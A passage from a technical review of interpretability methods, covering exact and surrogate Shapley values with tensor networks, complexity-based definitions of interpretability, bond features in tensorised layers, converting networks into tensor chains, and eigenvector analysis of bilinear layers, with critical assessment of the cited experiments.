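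Valverde and colleagues cite the theorem as evidence that tensor networks are explainable. They contrast neural networks, for which the problem is NP-hard, with "TN architectures", for which exact computation is possible. The contrast holds for tensor trains but not for tensor networks in general, where an exact procedure exists but may take exponential time.

Even for tensor trains, the theorem applies only to the number that the chain outputs. A chain of bond dimension 2 can represent a weighted sum of features, and applying a sigmoid to that sum gives the single neuron for which computing exact Shapley values is intractable. A user can therefore compute these values efficiently for a chain classifier's score, but not necessarily for a probability obtained by applying a nonlinear function to that score.

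A similar difficulty arises in anomaly detection, where Shapley values can divide an event's surprise, $-\ln P$, among its features. With $v(S) = -\ln P(x_S)$, they average the chain rule over all feature orders. In the two-question model, the "yes, no" event has probability 0.1 and a surprise of about 2.30, and each answer gets half of it. A Born machine gives every $P(x_S)$ exactly, but the logarithm prevents a single contraction from summing over all subsets. A single contraction also fails if absent features follow their distribution given the present ones, because each subset then requires division by a different probability.

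### Explaining another model through a surrogate

Most deployed models are not tensor trains, but one can query them on some subsets of features, fit a tensor network to the outputs, and compute Shapley values from the fitted network. Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2025) developed this approach, called TN-SHAP, in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*. The values are exact only for the fitted network, which is a surrogate for the original model.

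If the surrogate's output is within $\varepsilon$ of the original's for every subset, each Shapley value is within $2\varepsilon$ of the correct one. For an interaction among $k$ features, the bound is $2^k\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the error can be up to 0.2 for a single feature and 0.8 for an interaction among three. Researchers can rarely check every subset, so they measure fit by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the original's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. $R^2$ is an average over the tested examples, so it does not give a value for $\varepsilon$.

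Heidari and colleagues tested the method on small neural networks trained on three public data sets with eight or ten features. They fitted one tree network of bond dimension 16 to each group of 100 similar inputs, using about 250 queries to the original model. With so few features, they could also compute the correct values by enumeration. On data about the progression of diabetes, they compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of values are proportional:

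| | TN-SHAP | KernelSHAP-IQ, 100 queries | KernelSHAP-IQ, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| Pairs | 0.637 | 0.498 | 0.633 |
| Triples | 0.143 | 0.085 | 0.175 |

KernelSHAP-IQ is a sampling method. The surrogate was accurate for single features, mediocre for pairs and almost useless for triples, although exact interactions are one of the main attractions of the surrogate approach.

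The comparison may also be unfair to sampling. Ten features have only 1,024 subsets, so 10,000 queries should give nearly exact values. Yet with that many queries, four sampling and regression methods all reached the same similarity for single features, 0.992. They had apparently converged on values slightly different from the reference, perhaps because they filled in absent features differently.

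Heidari and colleagues report speedups of 25 to 1,000 times, but these figures exclude the time needed to fit the surrogate. For single features in the diabetes test, TN-SHAP took 2.8 milliseconds per input, compared with 87.5 for KernelSHAP-IQ with 100 queries. Including each input's share of the fitting time raises TN-SHAP's time to 68.2 milliseconds and reduces the speedup from about 31 times to 1.3.

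For molecules, *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) gives the surrogate the same graph as the molecule, with one core per atom and one bond index per chemical bond. An absent atom's features are set to average values. On the Mutagenicity data set, for molecules small enough to check by enumeration, the cosine similarity with the enumerated values was 0.993 for single atoms and 0.969 for pairs. These surrogates were more accurate than chains with the same number of parameters, and the chains' accuracy depended on the order of the atoms.

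Speed again depended on how often a user reused the surrogate. On 20 molecules, the surrogate took an average of 198 seconds to explain each one once, compared with 12 for GraphSHAP-IQ, a method designed for graph neural networks. After 50 queries on the same molecule, the surrogate was faster for 17 of the 20. With a quicker fitting procedure that took about four seconds, it was faster after more than five queries.

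In both studies, surrogates that fit the function well usually gave accurate Shapley values, but not always. In one of Heidari and colleagues' artificial tests, surrogates of bond dimension 2 had an average $R^2$ of 0.96 on the function and −0.45 on its single-feature Shapley values, which is worse than predicting their mean. The researchers attribute the negative score to the small variation in those values, which makes $R^2$ unstable. The result still shows that checking only the function can miss errors in the explanation. Heidari and Rabusseau also caution that interactions can be wrong even when $R^2$ on unseen subsets is high.

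Katar (2026), in *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions*, shows that the bond dimension needed at a cut, which determines how large the surrogate must be, equals, to within two, the number of linearly independent patterns of interaction between the features on either side. A bond dimension of 2 is enough for a model that only adds up separate effects, but it can also be enough for a model that multiplies one factor per feature, in which every group of features interacts. With 20 features there are more than a million such groups, so a compact surrogate can contain far more interactions than anyone could read.

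Katar also measured six language models on 24 sentences of twelve words, using all 4,096 subsets of the words in each sentence. The required bond dimensions were moderate, and smaller in the normal word order than in random orders. Groups of three or more words accounted for 14% to 27% of the variation in output. These results suggest that surrogates for language models are feasible on short texts, but that explanations limited to single words and pairs would miss a substantial part of the behaviour.

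### Complexity as a definition of interpretability

The tractability theorems fit a definition of interpretability that Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. Under this definition, one class of models is more interpretable than another for a given question about predictions if answering that question for the first belongs to a strictly easier complexity class.

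Barceló and colleagues compared three types of model with yes/no inputs and outputs: free binary decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees; perceptrons, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold; and multilayer perceptrons, which are ordinary neural networks.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ features change the output? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
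| Do some $k$ features suffice to fix the output? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing features give "yes"? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Complexity theorists believe that the class Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP. The results support the common view that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. They give no single ranking of trees and linear models, because the order depends on the question.

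Under standard assumptions, the definition makes tensor trains more interpretable than neural networks for marginal Shapley values, but it does not do the same for tensor networks in general. Tensor trains can also lose this advantage for other questions. A tensor train of bond dimension 2 can compute a perceptron's weighted sum, so counting the inputs for which a tensor train's score exceeds a threshold is at least as hard as the same problem for a perceptron, which is #P-complete.

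Even the effect of depth depends on what is being computed. Barceló and colleagues show that finding a small change to the input that alters the output is harder with 36 layers than with 6, for a restricted type of network and under a standard assumption. Marzouk and colleagues identify width as the main obstacle to computing Shapley values for binarized networks.

Later work has made the questions more realistic. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) restricts them to inputs that resemble real data, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) examines when explanations of combined models can be computed efficiently.

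The great strength of this approach is that it can prove that a class of models supports a certain kind of explanation, without relying on people's ratings. But the definition measures how much work a computer has to do relative to the size of the model, so a complete table of a function's outputs does very well. All three of Barceló and colleagues' questions can be answered in time polynomial in the size of the table, although a table for 30 yes/no features has more than a billion rows. Barceló and colleagues accept that most definitions of interpretability concern people, and they do not claim that theirs is the right one.

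### When exact values mislead

A Shapley value is exact only relative to a choice of what "absent" means. For the same function and the same input (1, 1), different baselines give these values:

| Baseline | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

All eight numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The second feature is either irrelevant or solely responsible, depending on the baseline. Heidari and Rabusseau describe the baseline as a modelling decision that their method takes as given.

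Even after averaging over a background distribution, the Shapley values depend on how absent features are filled in. Suppose the two features are always equal, and are both 0 half of the time. The marginal version gives 1.25 and 0.25, but it evaluates the model on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur. The conditional version, which fills in absent features given the present ones, gives 0.75 to each. It avoids impossible inputs but can give credit to a feature that the model does not use. For example, with the same data and $f = 2x_1$, it gives both features 0.5.

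Shapley values can also conflict with a natural idea of relevance, even when everyone agrees on the background. In this sense, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that fixes the prediction. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it outputs 2 if $x_2 = 1$ and −2 if $x_2 = 0$. At the input (1, 1), only the first feature is relevant, because the value of $x_1$ fixes the output by itself and the value of $x_2$ does not. If all four inputs are equally likely, the exact Shapley values are 0 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second.

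*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of variables, and warns that this can lead people to look for the wrong causes of a prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value. Marzouk and colleagues prove that exact values are easy to compute for decision trees, among other models, so approximation does not cause the problem.

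Defenders can reply that Shapley values measure something other than relevance. The second feature gets 0.5 because it matters on other inputs, where $x_1 = 0$, and the Shapley value includes those inputs by design. That defence is reasonable, but it means readers of an explanation must know which inputs the average covers. Marzouk and colleagues acknowledge the criticisms of SHAP and say they aim to analyse its complexity, not defend its foundations.

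## Bond indices as internal features of neural networks

The nonlinear steps between layers of a tensorised neural network prevent exact summation over the whole model, so any gain in interpretability has to come from within individual MPO layers. Hamreras, Singh and Orús (2025) argue in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* that bond indices can provide this gain, because they create internal features that an ordinary layer lacks. Singh and Orús work at Multiverse Computing, which sells tensor-network compression. The version of their paper available in September 2026 tests bond features on handwritten digits and compares them with those of an ordinary layer.

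### From a weight matrix to an MPO

To convert a weight matrix $W$ into an MPO, one splits each neuron's number into smaller indices, much as one splits a two-digit number into tens and units. In a layer with four inputs and four outputs, two binary indices $i_1$ and $i_2$ label the inputs, and $j_1$ and $j_2$ label the outputs. One then rearranges the 16 weights into a new matrix with a row for each pair $(i_1, j_1)$ and a column for each pair $(i_2, j_2)$. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives two cores:

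$$W_{(i_1 i_2),(j_1 j_2)} = \sum_\alpha A_{i_1 j_1 \alpha}\, B_{\alpha i_2 j_2}$$

The bond index $\alpha$ needs one value for each non-zero singular value. For larger matrices, one repeats the decomposition to get more cores.

The bond dimension differs from the matrix's ordinary rank. The 4×4 identity matrix has the highest possible rank, 4, but its bond dimension is 1, because it is a product of two 2×2 identity matrices. A 4×4 matrix with a 1 in each corner and 0 elsewhere has rank 1 but needs a bond dimension of 4.

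The bond dimension also depends on how the neurons are numbered. If one swaps neurons 2 and 4 among both the inputs and the outputs of the second matrix, the four 1s move into the top left quarter and the bond dimension falls from 4 to 1. The order of neurons in a trained hidden layer is usually arbitrary, so the bond index of a converted matrix is partly arbitrary too. A network trained with the MPO already in place, however, can adapt its neurons to their positions. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) points out that one can also usually split a matrix into factors of several different sizes, and that each split has its own rank.

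### The stack representation

Hamreras and colleagues obtain features from the bond index by applying the cores to the input one at a time. The layer in their main experiment has 128 inputs, arranged as a 16×8 table, and 16 outputs, arranged as a 4×4 table. It has two cores, joined by a bond of dimension 32. The calculation has two steps:

$$T_{i_2 j_1 \alpha} = \sum_{i_1} x_{i_1 i_2} A_{i_1 j_1 \alpha}, \qquad y_{j_1 j_2} = \sum_{i_2,\alpha} T_{i_2 j_1 \alpha}\, B_{\alpha i_2 j_2}$$

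The first step turns 128 numbers into 8×4×32 = 1,024, and the second turns these into 16. Each step is an ordinary linear layer in which most weights are zero. The first core, for example, applies the same weights separately for each of the eight values of $i_2$, so only one in eight entries of the corresponding 1,024×128 matrix can be non-zero. Hamreras and colleagues call this sequence of sparse layers the stack representation. They propose studying the 32 channels labelled by the bond index, in the middle of the stack, as one would study neurons.

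The same MPO can be written as several different stacks. Applying the second core first gives 16×4×32 = 2,048 intermediate numbers instead of 1,024, with the same outputs. Gauge freedom also allows inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse at the bond, which changes the intermediate features but not the outputs. Hamreras and colleagues regard these alternatives as complementary views of one computation.

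### Purity and class-specificity on MNIST

For their test, Hamreras and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier with two ordinary layers of 256 and 128 neurons, followed by the MPO and a final layer that scores the ten digits. They trained it for 20 epochs from each of five random starting points, and it classified 97.86% of test images correctly on average.

The main experiment uses a bond dimension of 32, the largest this MPO can use. At that size the layer can represent any 128×16 matrix, but its cores hold 3,072 weights, more than the 2,048 in the matrix it replaces. Hamreras and colleagues also tried smaller bond dimensions, down to 10, and the lowest of these do save weights. Accuracy stayed close to 98%, and the purity of the bond features, defined below, showed no clear trend.

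To get one number per bond value for each image, they averaged the 1,024 intermediate numbers over $i_2$ and $j_1$. For each of the 32 resulting features, they then found the 100 test images with the highest values and the 100 with the lowest. The purity of each group is the share of its images that show its most common digit, and the feature's best-tail purity is the higher of the two:

$$\text{best-tail purity} = \max\left(\frac{\max_c N_c^{+}}{100},\ \frac{\max_c N_c^{-}}{100}\right)$$

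Here $N_c^{+}$ and $N_c^{-}$ are the numbers of images of digit $c$ among the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked images. For one feature, all 100 of the highest-ranked images showed a 2, so its best-tail purity was 1, even though the most common digit made up only 59% of the 100 lowest-ranked images. Best-tail purity averaged 0.832 over all features and runs.

This is far above chance, since 100 images drawn at random would usually have a purity below 0.2. However, the two layers before the MPO have already learned to separate the digits. Random mixtures of the same 128 activations might also have high purity, and the paper does not include that comparison.

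Purity covers only the extremes, so Hamreras and colleagues also tested whether a feature responds to one digit or several. They calculated the feature's average value for each of the ten digits, then subtracted the mean of these averages from each and divided by their standard deviation. A feature counts as active for a digit if the absolute value of the result exceeds a chosen threshold. It is class-specific if it is active for exactly one digit and shared if it is active for more.

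The proportion of class-specific features depended almost entirely on the threshold. At 1.0, 98.75% of active features were shared. At 1.5, about half were class-specific. At 2.0, all were class-specific, but only 8 to 17 of the 32 features were still active, depending on the run. Hamreras and colleagues conclude that the bond features are mostly shared, with a smaller subset that becomes sharply class-specific at extreme activations.

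Arithmetic explains much of this pattern. The squares of ten standardised numbers always add up to 10. If two of the numbers are beyond ±2, their squares total more than 8, which leaves less than 2 for the other eight. That is possible but very unlikely, so at a threshold of 2.0 almost any active feature will be class-specific. Features made of ten random numbers from a normal distribution would behave in much the same way. On average, each would be active for about 3.5 digits at a threshold of 1.0, and about 11 of 32 would still be active at 2.0. The test therefore gives no evidence that the bond features are organised by digit.

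### The dense control

A comparison with an ordinary layer shows that purity carries information about the features. Hamreras and colleagues replaced the MPO with two dense linear layers, one from 128 numbers to 32 and one from 32 to 16, with no nonlinear step between them. They kept the rest of the network, the training and the analysis the same. The table shows the averages over five runs and the values expected for random numbers.

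| | MPO | Dense control | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 0.9786 | 0.9793 | – |
| Best-tail purity | 0.832 | 0.926 | – |
| Digits per active feature, threshold 0.5 | 6.49 | 6.49 | about 6.5 |
| Digits per active feature, threshold 1.25 | 2.24 | 2.31 | about 2.3 |
| Digits per active feature, threshold 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.02 | about 1.0 |

The dense layer had purer features than the MPO at almost equal accuracy. Hamreras and colleagues accept that the selectivity of the bond features is not unique to the tensor structure. Without the dense layer as a control, a reader could easily have taken a purity of 0.832, and features that each pick out a single digit, as evidence that MPOs are interpretable.

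It would be going too far to conclude that dense layers are inherently cleaner, because the averaging step puts the MPO at a disadvantage. Writing out the average gives

$$\bar T_\alpha = \sum_{i_1}\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{8}\sum_{i_2} x_{i_1 i_2}\Bigr)\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{j_1} A_{i_1 j_1 \alpha}\Bigr)$$

The 32 averaged features therefore depend on the input only through the averages of 16 groups of eight activations, whereas the dense control's features can use all 128 activations separately. The second core also receives all 1,024 numbers rather than their averages, so the purity scores describe averaged features that the network never uses.

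### More internal objects

Hamreras and colleagues reply that the control "refines, rather than weakens" their position. In their view, the advantage of an MPO is that it exposes more internal structure for researchers to examine, with a set of features at every bond and several equivalent stacks for each layer. They say this advantage never depended on the features being cleaner.

An MPO offers more intermediate quantities than a single weight matrix, but they are all linear functions of the layer's input. The 1,024 numbers in the middle of the stack are weighted sums of 128 activations, so they contain no information that those activations lack. Producing such quantities also doesn't require a tensor network, since any dense matrix can be written as a product of two or more matrices, for example by singular value decomposition, and each factorization gives another set of intermediate features.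 The dense control is a layer of this kind.

The features also depend on the gauge. Suppose one bond feature is 1 for images of the digit 0 and 0 for all other images, and another is 1 for images of the digit 6 and 0 for all other images. Both have a purity of 1. Rotating the two features by 45 degrees and undoing the rotation in the next core leaves every output unchanged, but one of the new features is equally high for 0s and 6s, so its purity falls to about 0.5. The dense control has the same freedom between its two layers, so both models' purity scores partly reflect the directions that training happened to produce. Putting the cores into a canonical form would remove most of this ambiguity, but Hamreras and colleagues do not report purity for canonical cores.

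They also propose calculating entropies from the singular values at a layer's bonds to measure how the layer's weights are correlated. These entropies do not depend on the gauge, but they do depend on how the neurons are numbered. In the example of the matrix with a 1 in each corner, swapping two neurons reduces the entropy from its maximum to zero.

Nobody has shown that bond features lead to better explanations. Hamreras and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the extra structure makes explanations more informative, more stable or closer to the causes of a model's behaviour. One could start by using bond features to predict the effect of removing part of a layer, then compare those predictions with ones based on the singular vectors of an ordinary weight matrix.

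### Tensorised sparse autoencoders

Hamreras and colleagues also suggest applying tensor networks to sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that rewrite a language model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The encoder selects the features, and the decoder holds a vector for each one. Replacing the encoder with a tensor network would break the selection into stages, and replacing the decoder with a tree might reveal a hierarchy. For example, the vectors for "red" and "blue" might share a core for colour near the top of the tree and differ only in the cores below it. They report no experiments on this proposal.

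The closest tested design is KronSAE, which Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*. Its encoder computes a smaller set of parent features, then combines them in pairs so that a final feature can be active only if both of its parents are. In the version they analysed most closely, 8,192 parents produce 16,384 final features. The pairing step is nonlinear, so the encoder is not an MPO.

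On activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, the final features scored higher than those of a standard sparse autoencoder in an automated test of interpretability, so factorising the encoder seems to have improved its output. The parents were much less interpretable than the final features, and some combined several meanings. If the intermediate stages of tensorised autoencoders were similarly hard to interpret, they would be a poor place to look for explanations.

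### Turning a whole network into a chain

In their 2025 privacy experiments, Pareja Monturiol and colleagues used single chains that imitate whole networks. They built each chain by querying the trained network as a black box on selected inputs.

The method relies on the fact that a few rows and columns can determine a whole table. If a 2×2 table is a plain product of two parts, and its first row is $(a, b)$ and its first column is $(a, c)$, then the remaining entry must be $bc/a$, provided $a$ is not zero. More generally, $r$ suitable rows and $r$ suitable columns determine any matrix of rank $r$. Cutting a chain of bond dimension $r$ at any bond gives a matrix of at most that rank, so a limited number of beginnings and endings can be enough to reconstruct it. The algorithm, called TT-RSS, works as follows:

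1. Choose some example inputs, called pivots, usually from the training data or a similar source.
2. For each position in the chain, create hybrid inputs that take the earlier features from one pivot and the later features from another. Try several values for the feature at that position, and query the network on every hybrid.
3. Arrange the answers as a matrix, mix its columns with a random rotation, and use a singular value decomposition to choose the bond dimension.
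4. Solve a set of linear equations to find the core that fits these answers together with those from the previous position.

With 100 pivots and two values per feature, this takes up to 20,000 queries per position, or about 2.9 million for an image of 144 pixels. Many of the hybrids are unlike any real input. An image with the top of a 3 and the bottom of a 7 may not look like a digit, but a classifier still assigns it to a class, and the algorithm uses that output to build the chain.

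The method works very well if the function is already a chain. For random chains with 100 features and bond dimension 10, 35 pivots were typically enough to recover the function to the limits of numerical precision in about four seconds. Neural networks are harder to recover. The next table gives median results on networks that classify small images, both for TT-RSS with 100 pivots and for cross interpolation, an older method that searches for its own pivots.

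| Task and method | Images classified differently | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Bars and stripes, 144 pixels, TT-RSS | 0.5% | 0.40 |
| Bars and stripes, 400 pixels, TT-RSS | 15.1% | 0.51 |
| MNIST, 144 pixels, TT-RSS | 20.7% | 5.51 |
| MNIST, 144 pixels, cross interpolation | 84.1% | 1.20 |

The relative error is the size of the difference between the chain's outputs and the network's, divided by the size of the network's outputs. A chain that always gave 0 would have a relative error of 1. The TT-RSS chain for MNIST had a relative error much greater than 1, although it usually chose the same digit as the network. Cross interpolation had a smaller error but agreed with the network on only 16% of images.

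The size of the error matters because exact queries use a chain's numerical outputs, not just its choice of class. Some of the error may be a scale factor that varies from image to image. This factor cancels in the class probabilities for a single image, but not in a marginal, which sums over many images. A chain can therefore agree with a network on most classifications and still give marginals that are badly wrong for the network.

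The voice classifiers from the privacy experiments were a more realistic test, with 500 frequency measurements as inputs. The networks were right about 82% of the time and the chains 70% to 75%. More pivots made the chains more accurate and the results less variable. A larger bond dimension did not have the same benefit and could reduce accuracy. The researchers attribute this to errors that accumulate along the chain.

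Ten further epochs of training raised the chains' accuracy to between 78% and 80%. However, training a chain on labelled data improves its answers without necessarily bringing it closer to the original network. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues acknowledge that on MNIST, training could bring a chain close to the network's 98% accuracy but would produce a different model.

### What researchers have interpreted so far

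The 2025 study demonstrated interpretability on the AKLT state, not on any of these image or voice classifiers. The AKLT state is a quantum state of a row of interacting spins and has an exact MPS with bond dimension 2. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues sampled its amplitudes as if its formula were unknown and rebuilt the MPS from the samples. They measured fidelity, the overlap between the original and rebuilt states after scaling both to length one. With 12 pivots, the fidelity was 1, an exact reconstruction, for rows of 100, 200 and 500 spins.

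They then used the cores to calculate an order parameter, a number whose sign shows which of two topological phases the state belongs to. This number does not depend on the gauge freedom that remains in the canonical form. Six pivots were enough to get the correct value of −1, even though the fidelity was below 1. The calculation succeeded in extracting meaning from the cores, but it depended on a physical theory that specified which quantity to calculate and what its sign would mean. No comparable theory exists for the cores of a voice classifier.

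The 2026 study of cancer treatment by Pareja Monturiol and colleagues came closer to interpreting a neural network. They averaged a chain's output over all features but one and measured how much the result changed when the remaining feature increased by one unit. For a chain built from a logistic regression, these sensitivities matched the regression's coefficients almost perfectly after rescaling. The match confirms that the conversion preserved the features' relative effects, but anyone with the original model could already read those effects from its coefficients.

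The researchers also fixed the cancer type in this chain and found that the sensitivities differed between types, which they present as an effect that linear models do not capture. But the original logistic regression has no interactions between cancer type and the other features, so each feature shifts the log-odds of a response by the same amount for every type. The same shift changes the probability less when the probability is close to 0, which would explain why all sensitivities were small for pancreatic cancer, where the model predicted very low response rates. Any other differences between types could come from errors in the conversion, so they are not evidence that the model learned effects for particular cancers.

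For chains built from small neural networks, the sensitivities followed a pattern similar to the regression's coefficients, but with larger differences in scale. These chains reproduced the networks less closely. On the largest group of patients, the chance of ranking a random responder above a random non-responder was 77% for the networks and 72% for chains built from outputs rounded to six levels. A few conversions failed and gave accuracies near 50%, so the researchers reported medians. They describe their analysis of the neural networks as "relatively limited". Agreement with a regression is weak evidence that the sensitivities are right for a neural network, because the network may have learned something different from the same data. One could check the sensitivities directly by changing one feature at a time in many sampled inputs and averaging the network's responses.

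## Polynomial networks analysed from their weights

The weights of a polynomial network give its whole function as a polynomial, so it doesn't need to be converted into a chain. Converting a trained network that way gives only an approximation, and often a poor one. Researchers have used the polynomial to extract features without running the model on data and, since May 2026, to calculate how similar two networks are.

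### The bilinear layer

*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed studying bilinear layers, in which each output is the product of two weighted sums of the inputs. In an ordinary layer, the nonlinear step in effect multiplies each weighted sum by a factor that depends on the input. In general, one can find this factor only by running the layer and comparing the numbers before and after the step, which Sharkey calls a circular explanation. In a bilinear layer, the factor is itself a weighted sum, so its weights show how it depends on each input.

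Take a layer with two inputs and one output:

$$g(\mathbf{x}) = (x_1 + x_2)(x_1 - x_2)$$

Its weights are $\mathbf{w} = (1, 1)$ and $\mathbf{v} = (1, -1)$. Multiplying every entry of $\mathbf{w}$ by every entry of $\mathbf{v}$ gives an interaction matrix, which determines the output:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad g(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i,j} B_{ij}\,x_i x_j$$

A layer with many outputs has one such matrix for each, and stacking the matrices gives the layer's tensor with three indices.

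The matrix $B$ contains more than the function needs. Its top right entry multiplies $x_1x_2$ and its bottom left entry multiplies $x_2x_1$, which is the same number, so the −1 and the 1 cancel. Only the symmetric part of $B$ affects the output, and one obtains it by averaging $B$ with its mirror image:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(B + B^{T}) = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The function is therefore $x_1^2 - x_2^2$. Swapping $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, or doubling one and halving the other, changes the weights but not the function's symmetric matrix. Studying this matrix instead of the weights therefore avoids the problem of gauge freedom in a single bilinear layer.

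A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $\mathbf{u}_i$, which turn the output into a sum of squares:

$$g(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})^2$$

Each eigenvector is a pattern. In effect, the layer measures how well the input matches each pattern, squares the result and multiplies it by that pattern's eigenvalue. In the example, the eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which correspond to the two inputs, and the eigenvalues are 1 and −1. A person would probably also say that the first input raises the output and the second lowers it.

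The method gives a less natural description of $x_1x_2$. The symmetric matrix for this function has ½ in both off-diagonal positions, and its eigenvectors are proportional to (1, 1) and (1, −1):

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1-x_2)^2$$

Eigendecomposition correctly represents the product of two different inputs, but not in a way anyone would explain multiplication. It gives a pair of eigenvectors with opposite eigenvalues, and neither makes sense without the other.

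### Patterns for handwritten digits

Pearce and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with one bilinear layer and calculated the eigenvectors for each digit's score. Eigenvectors with large positive eigenvalues mostly looked like a stroke of the digit or a typical example of it. For the digit 5, the first two matched the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two matched the bottom of the digit. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues were harder to interpret, but generally matched strokes that would make the image a different digit. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit had almost no effect on accuracy.

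The patterns were also consistent when Pearce and colleagues trained the same model several times. The top eigenvectors from different runs had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, and the similarity was generally higher for larger models. This is evidence that the runs learned similar functions, because the function determines the symmetric matrix. The raw cores of a chain, by contrast, can differ completely between two runs that learn the same function.

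The readability of the patterns depended on how the model was trained. Without measures against overfitting, the eigenvectors had large values at pixels near the edge of the image, which are almost always blank. Adding random noise to the training images removed most of these large values. In the earlier paper *Weight-based Decomposition*, models trained with noise and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) performed as well as models trained without them and had much cleaner patterns. A bilinear layer therefore does not guarantee readable features. The effect of noise on the number of important eigenvectors is unclear, because Pearce and colleagues say in their main text that noise reduces the number and in an appendix that noise increases it.

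A clean pattern can be misleading on its own. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 responded most strongly to three images of a 4. The researchers expect that a negative eigenvector, which matches horizontal lines in the middle of the image, cancels this response. Pearce and colleagues also describe a badly drawn 5 that matched the positive patterns for 5, 6 and 8 about equally well. The model classified it correctly because the negative patterns lowered the score for 5 the least. Adding up all the terms, which together equal the score exactly, shows this, but looking only at the most prominent pattern for each digit does not.

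### Tests with a known answer

A picture that looks like a 5 is weak evidence, because people are good at seeing digits in blurry images. Pearce and colleagues therefore also used a puzzle that Stephen Casper had set for interpretability researchers. A classifier labels an MNIST image "true" if it closely resembles one particular image of a 1, or the negative of that image, and "false" otherwise. The task is to work out this rule from the trained model. Earlier solvers found it by combining methods, but they needed the original data and a hint.

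The eigenvector method does not work on the puzzle's original network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same labels and decomposed the difference between its "true" and "false" scores. One eigenvalue was large and positive, the rest were close to zero, and the large one's eigenvector showed the hidden image. Because the layer squares the match between the input and this eigenvector, the image and its negative both score highly, as the rule requires. The network's bias, a constant it adds to each weighted sum, set the threshold between "true" and "false".

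This is the paper's best evidence that the eigenvectors describe what a model computes, because the correct answer was fixed in advance. But the researchers also knew that answer before they started, and the rule suits the method unusually well. The rule squares one match and compares the result with a threshold, which is what a single eigenvector does. A rule that needed dozens of eigenvectors would have been a harder test.

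Pearce and colleagues also tested whether the eigenvectors could predict the model's mistakes. They used the ten largest positive eigenvectors to calculate masks, which are patterns of pixel changes that should activate one eigenvector and none of the other nine. They did this without using any images or running the model. Adding a mask for the digit 3 to test images lowered accuracy and made the model answer "3" more often. Both effects were much smaller when the mask's pixels were shuffled. In a model trained without noise, changing only edge pixels that are used in fewer than 1% of images was enough to cause such mistakes.

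The masks show that the eigenvectors have a causal role, which pictures alone could not. But shuffled masks are an easy baseline to beat. Attackers usually calculate their changes to the input from a model's gradients, and comparing the masks with that method would show whether the eigenvectors reveal anything that gradients don't.

### Features of a language model

*Weight-based Decomposition* examines a very small language model trained on short, simple stories. The model is a transformer, the standard design for language models, but has only one layer. Its outputs have names, as a digit classifier's do. Because its inputs and outputs are words, one can look up which pairs of earlier words most favour a given next word. For an opening quotation mark, 99 of the 100 largest weights in one part of the model combined a verb of speech, such as "say" or "whisper", with a comma or colon.

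In a deeper model, most layers receive and produce numbers that don't correspond to particular words. To get features they could name, Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a layer's inputs and outputs. They could then calculate from the weights how the layer builds each output feature from pairs of input features. The autoencoders learn from the model's activations on a body of text, so this analysis doesn't use the weights alone.

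The main example comes from a six-layer model trained on the same kind of stories. One output feature makes words such as "good" more likely after a negation such as "not". The interaction matrix shows that this feature depends on two kinds of input feature, one for negation and one that makes negative words such as "bad" more likely. Each has a negligible effect without the other. If the story so far makes "bad" likely and the current word is "not", the layer shifts the prediction towards "good".

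This is an interaction between two different inputs, like $x_1x_2$, and it has the expected pair of opposite eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. An estimate from these two eigenvectors alone correlated at 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, or at 0.76 on the inputs where the feature was active.

Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example. They also measured how well a few eigenvectors predict the output features of three models with up to 335 million parameters. The correlation averaged about 0.65 with one eigenvector and was above 0.75 for most features with two. A correlation of 0.75 still leaves about 44% of the variation unexplained. These figures cover only inputs on which the feature was active, and Pearce and colleagues report that correlations were generally lower on other inputs. A few eigenvectors therefore predict how strongly a feature responds better than they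 predict whether it responds at all.

The results also depend on the autoencoder. Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same layer of their largest model, each for twice as long as the one before.

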